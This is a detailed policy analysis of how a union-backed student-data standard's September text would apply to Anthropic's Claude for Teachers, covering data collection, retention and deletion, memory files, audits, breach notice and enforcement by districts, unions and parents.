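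Anthropic uses a different version of the tool for safety, and authorized staff can link its results back to individual accounts. That work could fall under the safety exception, but the hardest condition to meet would be the limit on how much data a company processes. The system may have to scan every conversation to find a few dangerous ones. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the scan is necessary, but it would find it harder to justify keeping summaries of the harmless conversations. It also could not start with ordinary research and rely on the exception later. Anthropic passes aggregated results to its safety team when a research run reveals violations of its rules, but the September wording would not have allowed it to run that research on school data.

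## What Anthropic may collect and how long it may keep it

A company can obey a training ban and still collect more data about a class than it needs, or keep a class list for years after the children have left the school. Principles 2, 3 and 10 of the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard limit both. The details below come from the Standard's September text, and Anthropic's wording may differ. Modan reported that Anthropic's agreement lets schools control how long the company keeps data and when it deletes it. But in a district's Claude for Teachers organization, Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit.

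### What a product needs to know

Under Principle 2, a company may collect, process or store only what is "strictly necessary" to deliver the product the customer contracted for. That can include a student's school, class, course, assigned teacher, device or approximate location, but only if the product needs it.

The test is easier to apply to what a product gathers by itself than to what teachers upload. Claude needs names and reading scores to sort the sixth-grade class into groups. If the teacher's spreadsheet also has a column of discipline records, Anthropic receives that too, even though Claude doesn't need it. Anthropic can't reliably tell which columns a teacher will ask about next. So although a strict reading of the test could require it to discard the discipline records, in practice teachers still have to leave out data the task doesn't require.

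Anthropic has more to justify when it asks users for information. During a short setup, it asks new users of Claude for Teachers what they teach and where, so that Claude can tailor its replies. Claude needs the teacher's state to find the right academic standards, and the grade and subject to choose the right level. Asking for the school's name would be harder to justify, because Claude can plan a lesson on fractions without it.

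### Barred practices and who can allow them

Principle 2 also bars several practices unless the EDU Customer gives explicit written approval:

- tracking a person's precise location or monitoring location continuously, except for a documented safety or operational need
- behavioral tracking, keystroke logging and continuous monitoring of attention
- long-term profiling of students or educators
- collecting biometric data, which includes facial recognition, voiceprints, gaze tracking and "emotional inference"
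- collecting more than the current session, administrative controls or oversight require

A text-based tool for teachers has little use for gaze tracking, but emotional inference is closer to what teachers might ask for. If a teacher asked Claude whether a student's essay sounds depressed, Claude would be inferring an emotion from words rather than from a face or voice. The ban probably doesn't cover the essay, because emotional inference appears in a list of biometric data. The Academy has agreed to teach educators to avoid certain uses, including emotional or psychological assessment, but that commitment covers its courses and not the software.

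The approval has to be explicit, so a district that only clicks to accept a company's general terms has probably not given it. But the EDU Customer can approve a practice without asking parents or teachers, so a district could allow long-term profiling of its own teachers under a standard their union negotiated. To prevent this, teachers would need a clause in their labor contract.

The rule on parental consent for children under 13 is oddly placed in the same list, because a literal reading would let a district waive it in writing. The district still could not waive COPPA, because the Standard leaves all legal rights intact. The September text also requires the company to give districts a way to record whether each of these children has parental consent. The rule currently has little bearing on Claude for Teachers, because it concerns data collected from students, and under the DPA Anthropic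 collects none directly from them.

### New features

Before a company activates a material new feature or way of collecting data, it must complete a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of what the feature collects and what could go wrong. A change is material if it is reasonably likely to increase the risk to students' privacy or safety. Examples include new categories of data, biometrics, profiling, features that act on a user's behalf, and significant changes to retention. If Anthropic built a tool for Claude for Teachers that listened to lessons and reported which children had spoken, it would need to complete an assessment before activating the tool.

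The company carries out the assessment itself, following its "standard practices". It shares the documents only on request and under confidentiality terms, so a district that obtained one might not be allowed to show it to parents. Principle 2 also does not require the company to drop a feature that the assessment finds risky. Principle 9 gives districts more practical protection, because it requires the company to give notice of such features and let administrators switch them off.

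### Ownership, sale and location

Principle 3 gives ownership of all Covered Data "exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students" and does not mention teachers, so a lesson plan that a teacher writes with Claude would belong to the district. This is surprising because the unions had complained about companies taking teachers' work. The clause does keep the company from owning the plan, which addresses their main complaint. It probably wouldn't settle a dispute between a teacher and the district, since a contract between the district and Anthropic can't remove rights the teacher holds under a labor agreement.

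The company may not sell, license, share or transfer Covered Data, except to provide the service, comply with the law or "ensure the safety of minors". Principle 3 sets no conditions on the last exception. If a teacher uploaded an essay in which a girl described abuse at home, the company could apparently pass it to a child protection agency without asking the district. Many parents would want it to, but a district may prefer to agree in advance on whom the company will contact and whether it will tell the school.

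Principle 3 also bans any use of Covered Data for advertising, without exception, in addition to its ban on research and product development.

The company must keep Covered Data in the European Union or North America, which rules out data centers in the United Kingdom. The clause uses the word "maintain", which a company could argue covers storage but not processing on a server abroad that keeps nothing. The Academy's checklist is stricter, because its privacy officer must confirm that the company both stores and processes the data in those regions. A district that wants the stricter rule can require both in its agreement.

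Customers can export their data at any time, free of charge, in common formats such as JSON, CSV or PDF. The company must identify and justify anything it leaves out. It must also tell customers what categories of data it processes, how long it keeps them, where it stores them, which subprocessors it uses and how it controls access. It can provide this information through a portal, in a report or in answer to a request.

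### Memory files

A memory file might record that a teacher likes short texts, or that a boy in the weakest reading group has started speech therapy. Under the September text, anyone about whom the product keeps Student Data must be able to see the memory file in plain language, delete it permanently and use the service with memory switched off. For younger students, a parent can do this through the EDU Customer. Anthropic may not require people to use memory in order to use the product, and it may use a memory file only to serve the individual user.

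The drafters seem to have assumed that students would have accounts. In Claude for Teachers, the boy has no account, and the note about speech therapy is in his teacher's. His parents should be able to see the note and have it erased, but they would have to ask the district, which would have to look in the teacher's account. This process fits the DPA, under which Anthropic forwards families' requests to the customer and generally helps it respond within 45 days. The bigger problem is that the parents are unlikely to know the note exists.

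Claude's ordinary memory controls already do much of what the September text requires. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* explains that users can edit or delete individual memories, or permanently reset them all. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, race or religion. This default might keep the speech therapy out of Claude's memory, but probably not a reading score. Administrators can also disable memory for a whole organization, according to VentureBeat.

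Deleting a memory may not be enough, because Claude has a separate setting that lets it search past chats. If the teacher deletes the memory but keeps the chat it came from, Claude could find the same fact again. A family that asks for erasure needs the district to delete the chat as well.

The September text also tells the EDU Customer to switch off any memory feature that its retention settings, or equivalent controls, do not cover. This is probably closer to advice than to an enforceable duty, since the text elsewhere disclaims any new obligations for customers. Anthropic's custom retention periods apply to chats, projects and artifacts, but its instructions do not mention memory, so a district should ask Anthropic whether memories ever expire.

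### Who sets the retention period

Principle 10 forbids a company from keeping Covered Data longer than needed to deliver the service, up to a maximum described in Principle 3. But Principle 3's only time limits begin when the customer starts a deletion, so it sets no maximum for data that nobody has tried to delete. For prompts and outputs, the September text applies the retention setting the customer has chosen.

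If a district never chooses a retention period, Anthropic's default applies. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* confirms that the company keeps data indefinitely unless an owner sets a period of at least 30 days. Anthropic could defend the default under Principle 10, because saved conversations are part of what the product offers, but old class lists could still build up until the contract ended.

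The way Anthropic counts the period also matters:

- The clock starts at the last activity, and opening a chat counts. With a 30-day limit, a chat that a teacher last opens on 1 March disappears after 31 March. If the teacher looks at it again on 30 March, the 30 days start over.
- A chat inside a project, which is a workspace for related chats and files, follows the project's period. Anthropic keeps projects indefinitely by default, so a district that sets a limit only for chats will not clear class lists stored in projects.
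- Artifacts, such as worksheets that Claude creates, mostly have their own period. The limit does not delete an artifact that someone has published with a public link.
- Some features fall outside these controls altogether, including several that run Claude Code in the cloud.

A single retention period for all data avoids the gap between chats and projects. Districts have reasons not to make it too short. Teachers may want last year's lesson plans, and a parent who asks why Claude put a child in the lowest reading group can learn little if the chat has been deleted. FERPA also forbids schools from destroying education records while a parent's request to see them is pending.

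Teachers with individual accounts can't set a custom data retention period. According to Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?*, only Enterprise customers can do so, and individual teachers are on a version of the Team plan.

### Zero data retention

An addendum to the September text offers three retention settings: session only, a maximum number of days, or a custom schedule. In it, the Academy says it intends to have prompts and outputs from its own accounts deleted at the end of each session unless it expressly chooses a longer period for a specific educational purpose.

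Ordinary Claude chat does not appear to offer zero data retention. Anthropic limits it to eligible APIs, products that run on an organization's own API key, and Claude Code on Enterprise plans. For Claude Code, Anthropic must also approve the account and enable the option separately, according to its *API and data retention*. Even incognito chats, which do not use or create memories, stay on Anthropic's servers for 30 days by default. If the addendum Anthropic signed has the same wording, the Academy would have to accept at least 30 days of retention for Claude chat, use Claude through the API, or negotiate an exception.

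Because the company keeps no copy of the data under zero data retention, the September text also makes the Academy solely responsible for keeping any records it needs and requires it to acknowledge this in writing. For a school in the same position, zero retention would protect a class list from a breach at the company, but if someone later questioned what Claude wrote, the school would have only what its teachers had saved.

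### How long deletion takes

If a district whose agreement includes the September wording deletes its autumn chats on 1 March 2027, Anthropic has 180 days, until 28 August 2027, to remove them from its active systems.

The deadline for backups is less certain. The company must delete backup copies, or make them "commercially unrecoverable", in cycles "not to exceed 180 days", but the clause does not give a starting point. If the 180 days begin when the district deletes the chats, the backups must also be gone by 28 August. If they begin only once the chats have left the active systems, the company has until 24 February 2028, almost a year after the district deleted them. The reference to purge cycles supports the later date, since a backup system usually clears old copies after the live data has gone, but the guiding principle of protecting students in cases of doubt supports the earlier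 one. A district can avoid the uncertainty by writing a final date into its agreement, and it can ask the company to confirm in writing when the deletion is complete.

Anthropic's own terms require faster deletion, but the 30-day deadline in its DPA begins when the contract ends, not when a customer deletes something. During the contract, the DPA requires deletion on request "within a reasonable time period". The confidentiality clause in the K-12 Terms requires Anthropic to destroy a customer's content "promptly upon request", except for copies in automatic backups and copies the law requires. Only Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a specific period for data a customer deletes, saying that deleted conversations leave the back-end storage within 30 days.

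| Event on 1 March 2027 | The September text | Anthropic's terms and practice |
|---|---|---|
| The district deletes chats but keeps using Claude | Active systems by 28 August 2027; backups by then or by 24 February 2028 | "Reasonable" time under the DPA; normally by 31 March 2027 |
| The district's contract ends | No fixed deadline for deletion | All copies by 31 March 2027, with exceptions |
| Nobody deletes anything | The district's retention setting applies | Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely unless the district has set a period |

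The September text adds some protection after a contract ends. The company must still delete data when the customer tells it to, and this duty lasts for two years or for as long as the company holds any of the data, whichever is longer. If Anthropic found a forgotten copy of the class list in 2031, the district could still order it to delete the copy. When the Standard itself ends, the company must let customers export their data for at least 30 days before deleting it. A district whose Claude contract ends on the same day should export early, because the DPA requires Anthropic to finish deleting within those 30 days.

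### Keeping the stronger protection

A district that adopts the Standard should not have to accept 180 days in place of the DPA's 30. Under clause 1A of the September text, nothing in the Standard reduces any greater protection in the law or in the customer's own agreement, and no one may use the Standard to weaken a right that the customer, its students or their data would otherwise have. The K-12 Terms' stricter ban on training should therefore still apply too.

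The clause protects a district only if the district's contract includes it. Anthropic may add the Standard's protections in different words, and an addendum that copied the 180-day period but left out clause 1A could create the conflict that the clause was meant to prevent. The September text recommends that each agreement specify which document controls. A district could specify in its agreement that the shorter deletion period applies.

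Clause 1A gives less protection to the 30-day period stated on the help page. Anthropic can revise that page at any time, and a district would struggle to show that a page explaining normal practice is part of its agreement. A district that wants a firm deadline for deleting data during the contract should ask for one.

### What may remain after deletion

The September text allows a company to keep some data after the customer deletes it if the law requires it, a legal hold applies, or the data is needed for safety work. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve evidence for a dispute. If parents sue a district in February over their child's placement in a reading group, the company may have to keep the chat in which Claude suggested the groups, even after the March deletion. The hold should cover that chat and related records, not the district's whole archive.

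Safety is the exception most likely to cause disagreement. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, when a sixth grader would be about 18. Under the September text, the company may keep Covered Data for safety only as long as reasonably necessary, so it could not rely on a fixed period alone. Keeping a chat for two years might be justified if someone used a stolen account to plan an attack, but it would be much harder to justify if a classifier had mistakenly flagged a student's essay about a school shooting in the news.

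When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic normally keeps a copy of the data for five years. The September text makes no exception for feedback, so once the district deletes its data, Anthropic should delete those copies too. It may have trouble finding them because they no longer carry the customer's ID. The deletion rules do not apply to Telemetry Data.

### Do "Covered Models" change this for schools?

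Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company keep inputs, outputs and other data from the use of "Covered Models" and review them for safety. This clause overrides any special promise on retention, such as zero data retention. Covered Models are unrelated to Covered Data, despite the similar name. The K-12 Terms incorporate the *Service Specific Terms*, so the clause applies to school accounts, but only when somebody uses a Covered Model.

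The clause does not name the covered models, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated on 9 June 2026; Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 31 August; and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. These are Anthropic's most capable models, and the company keeps their prompts and replies for at least 30 days by default. Only the Fable models are relevant to schools, because the Mythos models are limited to approved partners.

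Most teachers probably can't reach Fable through a school account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that people with standard Team seats must pay for it with usage credits, and individual teacher accounts have neither billing nor premium seats. In a district organization, administrators decide which models are available, and the district would probably also have to pay for Fable. Administrators should still watch which models are enabled, because seven days after the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic added it to every Enterprise role that already had a Fable model, unless an administrator had opted out. A district that had enabled Fable 5.1 could therefore have received Fable 5.2 in mid-November without deciding to.

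Even then, the retention rule would change little. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it affects only organizations that had zero data retention, because Claude chat and Cowork on Enterprise plans already keep data in the standard way. A district with zero data retention for Claude Code would lose it when using Fable, unless Anthropic agreed otherwise. On the same page, Anthropic promises that only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations and that a tamper-proof log records every access. But it makes those promises to organizations affected by the rule, so they may not cover the data of a district using ordinary chat.

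The clause could matter more in future because it sets no maximum period and Anthropic alone decides which models it covers. If Anthropic designated the model teachers use every day, a public district might not be able to invoke its protection against material changes to the terms, because the terms themselves would not have changed.

A district with the September wording would have a better argument, because that wording limits safety work to the minimum data necessary. Anthropic's case for keeping every conversation is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen enterprise credentials. Schools face the same risk, because a thief could steal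 a teacher's login.

Anthropic's argument that it must hold the data is weaker now that it has announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. The announcement followed discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, many of whom found the 30-day rule difficult. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. A district could reasonably ask for the same treatment, though a small one may lack the staff to run its own storage. Districts could also leave the Fable models switched off.

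## How the promises can be checked and enforced

If Anthropic trained a model on a school's data, the school probably wouldn't notice, because Claude would answer as usual and the copying would happen on servers that no teacher or district can see. The Standard relies mostly on Anthropic to report its own conduct, but it gives the unions and school districts substantial powers once they have evidence.

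Most of those powers are in Principle 5 of the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard. The details below come from the September text, and Anthropic's wording may differ. The Anthropic text does let the Academy end the company's participation if the company fails to cure a material breach in the time Principle 5 allows.

### Testing the model

A district could plant false data to test whether a company trains on student records. It could upload a roster that includes an invented student with an unusual name and a made-up phone number, then ask each new version of Claude for the number. The request would have to come from an account outside the district, so that saved chats could not supply the answer. A correct answer would be strong evidence of training, provided the roster had not leaked elsewhere.

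If a model gives a wrong answer when asked for a student's details, that proves very little about whether it was trained on them, because models seldom repeat a detail they saw only once, and a company might strip out names and phone numbers before training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found subtler traces of training data by comparing the probabilities a model gave to student essays, but people who use Claude for Teachers can't see those probabilities. Proof of a violation is more likely to come from the company's records, a whistleblower or documents that a court forces the company to hand over.

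### The signed statement

If the Academy asks, the September text requires a senior officer of the company to sign a statement that the company used no Covered Data for training in the past twelve months, apart from permitted safety work. The clause is headed "Annual Confirmation Required" but begins "Upon request", so the company doesn't have to provide the statement in a year when the Academy doesn't ask. The Academy evidently plans to ask, since its yearly checklist includes receiving and reviewing the statement.

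The company doesn't have to attach any evidence, and the officer may rely on what engineers report. Sparks observed that AI companies sometimes seem unsure what data their tools might collect, and gave Anthropic's August clarification about student work as an example. The signature still has some value, because a careful officer will ask questions before signing, and a company that had denied in writing that it trained on school data would find it hard to excuse a later violation as a misunderstanding.

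Only the Academy is entitled to the statement, and it does not have to publish the statement or send it to districts. A district that wants a copy should ask for one when it adds the Standard to its agreement.

### Safety records and access logs

The company must also keep records of any safety work that uses school data, including the work's purpose, the data retention period and the safeguards. These records could show that staff used a student's message to correct a self-harm detector and then deleted the message, but not whether another team had trained Claude on lesson plans.

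The rule on safety records also begins with "Upon request". Read literally, it lets a company wait to start keeping records until someone asks for them, and by then it may be too late to document earlier work. A company would be unwise to rely on that reading, because it has to prove that its safety work meets the conditions.

Access logs are more promising evidence of training. An addendum requires the company to log all access to Covered Data, including the time, the user and the action. To train a model on teachers' chats, a person or program must first copy them from where the company stores them, and that should leave a log entry. The entry might not show what happened to the copy, but it would give an investigator a place to start.

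The company must keep these logs for only 180 days. By the time an officer signs a statement about the past year, the company may have deleted the logs from the first half of that year, so the Academy would need to check them at least twice a year. The September text gives the Academy a right to query the logs but does not mention districts. Anthropic's DPA says the company logs its employees' access to systems that hold customer data, but it gives no specific retention period for security logs beyond "appropriate timeframes".

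### Certificates, training summaries and the trust page

*Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026) reported that the AFT described the agreement as requiring third-party audits for compliance. However, the September text's "Third-Party Audits" section requires certifications, none of which tests compliance with the Standard itself.

For SOC 2 Type II, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The auditor might check that only approved staff could open a customer database, but would not normally search the training data for a class list. ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 cover how a company manages information security and privacy. ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems, is the most relevant to the training ban because it deals with how a company governs the data its AI uses. A certificate shows that a company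 has a process, but employees can still ignore it.

Principle 4 requires the company to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the data it used to train its models. A company that had trained on forbidden school data would probably omit it from the summary, which would make the summary misleading. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that mislead the public about how they use data.

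The company must also keep a public trust page and update it at least quarterly. The page lists certifications, audit summaries and known security incidents that affected education customers, so a parent could learn about a hack there. A company that secretly trained on school data could argue that the training was not a security incident and leave it off the page.

### A district's own audit

Unlike the September text, Anthropic's DPA lets districts audit the company's compliance with its terms. A district may do the audit itself or use an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The two sides must agree on the scope and timing. Anthropic can refuse a second audit within twelve months unless there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires one.

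The cost of an audit will deter most districts. The district pays for the audit. It also covers Anthropic's reasonable expenses, unless privacy law requires the audit or the audit follows a security breach. The district may use the results only to meet its own regulatory audit requirements or to confirm compliance, which could prevent it from sharing them with parents or a neighboring district.

The audit right also has a gap on training, because Anthropic's explicit training ban is in the K-12 Terms, not the DPA. An auditor could still check whether Anthropic had trained on a roster with names, which would violate the DPA's limits on personal data, but might have no right to check for training on a lesson plan that names nobody. The Standard allows a district to add the Standard's protections to the DPA at no cost, which would extend the audit right to the whole ban.

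### Does forbidden training require notice?

The September text requires a company to notify a district within 72 hours of confirming or reasonably suspecting a "Breach". The first notice may be incomplete, but it must identify what the company is still investigating, and the company must then send updates.

Anthropic's DPA sets a 48-hour limit, but the shorter deadline does not always mean earlier notice. Suppose Anthropic suspects at 9 a.m. on Monday that a hacker has stolen chats, and confirms it at 9 a.m. on Friday. The September text would require notice by Thursday morning. The DPA has no express rule for suspected breaches, so Anthropic could argue that its 48 hours began on Friday and ended on Sunday. A district that adds the Standard should keep both deadlines.

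Neither deadline clearly applies to forbidden training. Both versions of the Standard define a Breach as unauthorized access to Covered Data, or its unauthorized disclosure, alteration or destruction. That definition fits a hack better than a company's misuse of data it already holds. A district could argue that engineers who copied chats for training had no authority to access them for that purpose, and the principle of protecting students in cases of doubt supports this. The DPA's definition is narrower because it requires a failure of Anthropic's security.

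Another clause of the DPA requires Anthropic to tell the customer promptly if it determines that it can no longer meet its data-processing obligations. The customer may then take steps to stop any unauthorized use. This may help, but it depends on Anthropic recognizing and admitting the problem. A district could avoid the uncertainty by requiring in its agreement that Anthropic give notice of any prohibited training within 48 hours.

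### From complaint to revocation

If a former employee tells the Academy that Anthropic has trained a model on teachers' chats, the September text requires the Academy and Anthropic to first try in good faith to agree on a remedy. If Anthropic can fix the breach, it gets a "reasonable" time to do so, depending on the risk, the complexity and how long a fix takes to build and test. The text sets no maximum. While Anthropic is working diligently on the fix, the Academy and the AFT may not revoke its participation just because it hasn't finished.

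If the two sides disagree about whether a breach occurred, how much time the company needs or whether the fix is good enough, senior representatives must consult before any revocation. A company could use these steps to delay, though it would have to show progress.

This process doesn't work well for forbidden training, because deleting the copied chats would not remove them from the model. The September text allows corrective measures that provide "substantially equivalent or greater protection", so Anthropic might offer an unlearning method and stricter internal controls instead. The Academy could reply that Anthropic gets time to fix only a "remediable" breach, and that existing unlearning methods don't reliably remove the data.

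If a material or repeated breach remains unresolved, the Academy or the AFT may revoke the company's participation. The company must then immediately stop claiming to meet the Standard and must report the termination on its trust page. The Academy and the AFT may announce the revocation and describe the reason in general terms, but they may not present a disputed allegation as settled. The company normally gets at least five business days to comment on a draft of the announcement.

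Revocation would embarrass Anthropic shortly after it used the agreement to answer its critics, and the AFT wants schools to exclude companies that don't meet the Standard. Revocation would not cancel the protections in any district's contract, so those districts could still enforce them.

### Going to court

The Academy, the AFT and districts can ask a court for an injunction, an order requiring the company to stop, without completing these steps first. The September text lists "prohibited AI training" among the grounds for immediate action. An injunction is the Standard's strongest remedy because training is hard to reverse.

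US courts usually grant an urgent injunction only if the party asking for it is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. Such harm is easier to show because a child's details are difficult to remove from a model. Showing that the party is likely to win requires evidence that outsiders will struggle to obtain before a lawsuit.

An order to stop training would also leave any finished model in use. The Academy could ask the court to make Anthropic destroy the model, as WW International agreed to do with its algorithms in the FTC settlement. But the September text does not mention this remedy, and a judge might be reluctant to order it in a contract dispute, particularly if millions of people outside schools used the model.

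### What each party can do

Principle 5 of the Standard gives the AFT its own power to revoke a company's participation and seek an injunction, even though the AFT is not a contracting party. Weingarten signed the September text as the union's president, but on behalf of the Academy. Principle 5 gives the UFT no role.

| | Evidence it can ask for | Action it can take |
|---|---|---|
| The Academy | The signed statement, certifications and access logs | Revoke participation, announce it, and sue |
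| The AFT | Nothing separate from the Academy | Revoke participation, announce it, and probably sue |
| A district that has added the Standard | Whatever its agreement provides, including an audit under the DPA | End the contract, and seek damages or an injunction |
| A district that has not | Audit reports and an audit under the DPA | Enforce the K-12 Terms and the DPA |
| A parent | Information about their own child, usually through the district | Complain to the district or a regulator |

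A district can enforce the Standard's protections only once they are part of its own agreement, as Fortune (2026) reported of Microsoft's version. The district could then end its contract or seek damages, but both remedies are weak against Anthropic because Claude for Teachers is free. Anthropic would lose no revenue if the district left. The September text offers only the damages available under the district's own agreement or the law, and the K-12 Terms generally cap damages at $100 for a free product.

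A district could therefore spend thousands of dollars proving that Anthropic had trained on its students' data and recover $100, unless its agreement or state law lifted the cap. A district that adds the Standard should ask Anthropic to exempt violations of the training ban from the cap. It should also make sure it can seek an injunction in court, because the K-12 Terms require arbitration of disputes unless state law prohibits it.

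The Academy would have a different problem with damages. It might be unable to show that it had lost anything itself, because the data belongs to districts and students.

Parents have the fewest rights to enforce the promises, although they have the most at stake. The September text does not give them a right to sue under the Standard, and it expressly bars outsiders from enforcing some promises, including those about informational materials for families and the independent study of fairness. A parent who suspected that Anthropic had trained on a child's essay could try to persuade the district, the Academy or the AFT to act. The parent could also complain to the FTC or a state attorney general, or sue if a state law allowed it.

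### Two years, or sixty days

The Standard contains two clauses on how long the agreement lasts, and they don't match. Part I of both versions sets a two-year term that both sides must renew in writing. Under Part II of the September text, the agreement continues "for the term specified in the applicable service agreement". The service agreement is the contract under which the company supplies its product.

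The difference could matter if the Academy signed a one-year contract to use Claude. Under Part I, Anthropic would remain bound until autumn 2028, but under Part II it could argue that the agreement had ended a year early. With a three-year contract, the Academy could argue that the Standard continued into 2029 without renewal. The two-year term is probably the better reading, because Part I also sets out how to renew it and because a company can sign the Standard without supplying anything to the Academy. A one-sentence amendment would remove the doubt.

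Neither clause guarantees two years, because the September text lets a company leave on 60 days' written notice without giving a reason. If Anthropic's version has the same exit right, the company could give notice on 1 March 2027 and leave by 30 April. The Academy has no matching right to end the agreement without a breach, but it can stop using the product.

A district that had already added the protections to its own contract would keep them for as long as that contract required, but districts that hadn't yet asked would lose the chance to insist on them. Districts therefore have reason to ask early, even if they have no immediate concerns about Claude.

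### What continues afterwards

The bans on selling school data and training models on it outlast the agreement, but the signed statement, the safety records and the access logs are not on the list of surviving duties. If Anthropic left in 2027, the Academy might no longer be able to make an officer confirm that the company was still obeying the training ban.

The September text contradicts itself on reporting breaches after the agreement ends. Principle 9 keeps the duty in place as long as the company or a subprocessor holds the district's data or can access it, but Principle 10 ends it after two years, or sooner if the company no longer holds the data. Suppose the agreement ended in October 2028 and a hacker stole a forgotten class list in 2031. Principle 9 would require the company to tell the district, but under Principle 10 the duty would have expired in October 2030.

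Sparks described the duty as permanent, which is close to Principle 9. That reading also protects students better, so it fits the guiding principle better. State breach laws may require notice regardless of how the duty is read.

### Can schools enforce a contract?

Fairplay's executive director, Josh Golin, welcomed the protections in the Microsoft agreement but argued that it left schools to carry out and enforce the contract, "which they are not in a position to do" (Fairplay, *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft*, 2026). He wanted regulators to do that work, under industry-wide standards that attorneys general could enforce and individuals could sue over.

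The unions responded that nobody else had acted. Weingarten called the agreement "ironclad" and said it had "real teeth", according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also said it needed to be backed by measures including audits and legal enforcement.

Golin's objection applies at least as well to Anthropic's agreement. A district has to ask for the protections, negotiate the wording and perhaps pay for an audit, when the company's liability may be only $100. Early interest in Microsoft's version suggests that many districts will not ask. In December, Keierleber reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the protections, a month after they became available. That is roughly one in 500 US districts, and some of those may not sign.

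But not every district has to investigate. If New York City proved that Anthropic had trained a model on its teachers' chats, other districts could use the evidence, and the Academy could act for schools without lawyers. Some of the company's duties are also easy to check. For example, the September text gives a company 90 days to produce plain-language materials about its products for educators and families. Microsoft published a guide for parents on 2 December, 86 days after signing.

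Golin's other criticisms apply less to Anthropic. He said the agreement avoided the question of whether students should use AI in school at all, and warned that students who used it there would keep using it at home without protection. Claude for Teachers has no student users, so Anthropic's agreement mainly concerns what adults type and upload. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI, called Microsoft's standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not adequately address AI's effects on children's wellbeing and learning. A data contract can't do much about those effects, but they are less direct when only the teacher uses the product.

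Golin also told Gecker that the standards would work only if every company signed, especially the largest. The Standard gives a district no rights against a company that hasn't signed it. Anthropic's signature helps, but as of September, Google, the leading supplier of education technology to US schools, had not said whether it would offer similar protections. Keierleber reports that in early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate Google, which had said it would cut off Google Search for any district that turned down its AI tools.

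### What the privacy experts said about Claude

Two experts Langreo interviewed in July criticized Anthropic directly. Amelia Vance objected that FERPA binds schools, not companies, and added that a district has to tell a company which FERPA exception allows the company to receive student records. Mark Racine, the former Boston technology leader, said many companies had "kind of ignored" federal and state student data laws for years.

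A contract partly resolves the problem Vance raised, because it lets a district hold Anthropic directly responsible for commitments that FERPA does not require of the company. Weingarten made a similar case for the Standard, arguing that existing privacy law was not written for AI. But the contract can't give a teacher the authority to share student records, so if a teacher uploads them without permission, the district may have a FERPA problem even if Anthropic obeys every clause.

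Racine's main concern was that districts need to know which tools their teachers use and what data they upload. The district version of Claude for Teachers makes that possible, but only for accounts inside the organization. The Standard doesn't help a district find out about a class list uploaded to a teacher's personal account, and a district can't enforce promises about data it doesn't know the company has.

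### Can the Academy police its funders?

The Academy decides whether to request the signed statement, whether a breach is serious and whether to revoke a company's participation. Microsoft and Anthropic, the two companies it has to judge so far, help fund it. Critics have objected to that funding since 2025, and it matters more now that the Academy has enforcement powers. A biased Academy could protect a company just by not requesting the statement, and outsiders might never know.

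The Academy may be more reluctant to punish Microsoft, which pledged 25 times as much as Anthropic. Losing Anthropic's small share would hardly threaten the Academy, although it might hesitate to punish any sponsor if that could alarm the others. The AFT can revoke a company's participation on its own, and districts that have added the Standard to their contracts can enforce those contracts without the Academy's permission. Weingarten has answered critics of the funding by saying that the companies kept their promise not to interfere with the Academy's courses, but they would find it harder to accept a public accusation of misusing children's data than to leave a curriculum alone.

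Anthropic's promise to defend the Academy and the AFT in lawsuits over its product creates another conflict. Under the September text, the promise applies only if they let Anthropic control the defense and any settlement. If a district sued both Anthropic and the Academy over forbidden training, the Academy might have to rely on Anthropic's lawyers while deciding whether to punish Anthropic. It could refuse Anthropic's help, but would then have to pay for its own defense.

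The Academy could answer much of this criticism by publishing each company's signed statement every year, along with the date the Academy requested it. The September text does not require this, but its only limits on publication concern confidential information and statements about a revocation.

### The case for legislation

Fairplay worried that the agreement would "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking they did not need to restrict AI in schools. The unions have not encouraged that conclusion. Weingarten said in September that the AFT would "keep fighting" for federal and state standards, and in November she hoped to see the safeguards "embedded in law", Modan reported. She appears to be calling for legislation in general, not endorsing a particular bill.

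Prospects for federal AI legislation are poor. Common Dreams reported that bipartisan bills had failed to pass and that President Trump had joined the industry in trying to stop states from passing their own AI rules.

A law could still do several things that the unions can't do by contract. It could bind Google and other companies that have not signed, protect teachers who use individual accounts, and let parents sue. It could also give a regulator the power to inspect a company's training data, which nobody has under the September text.
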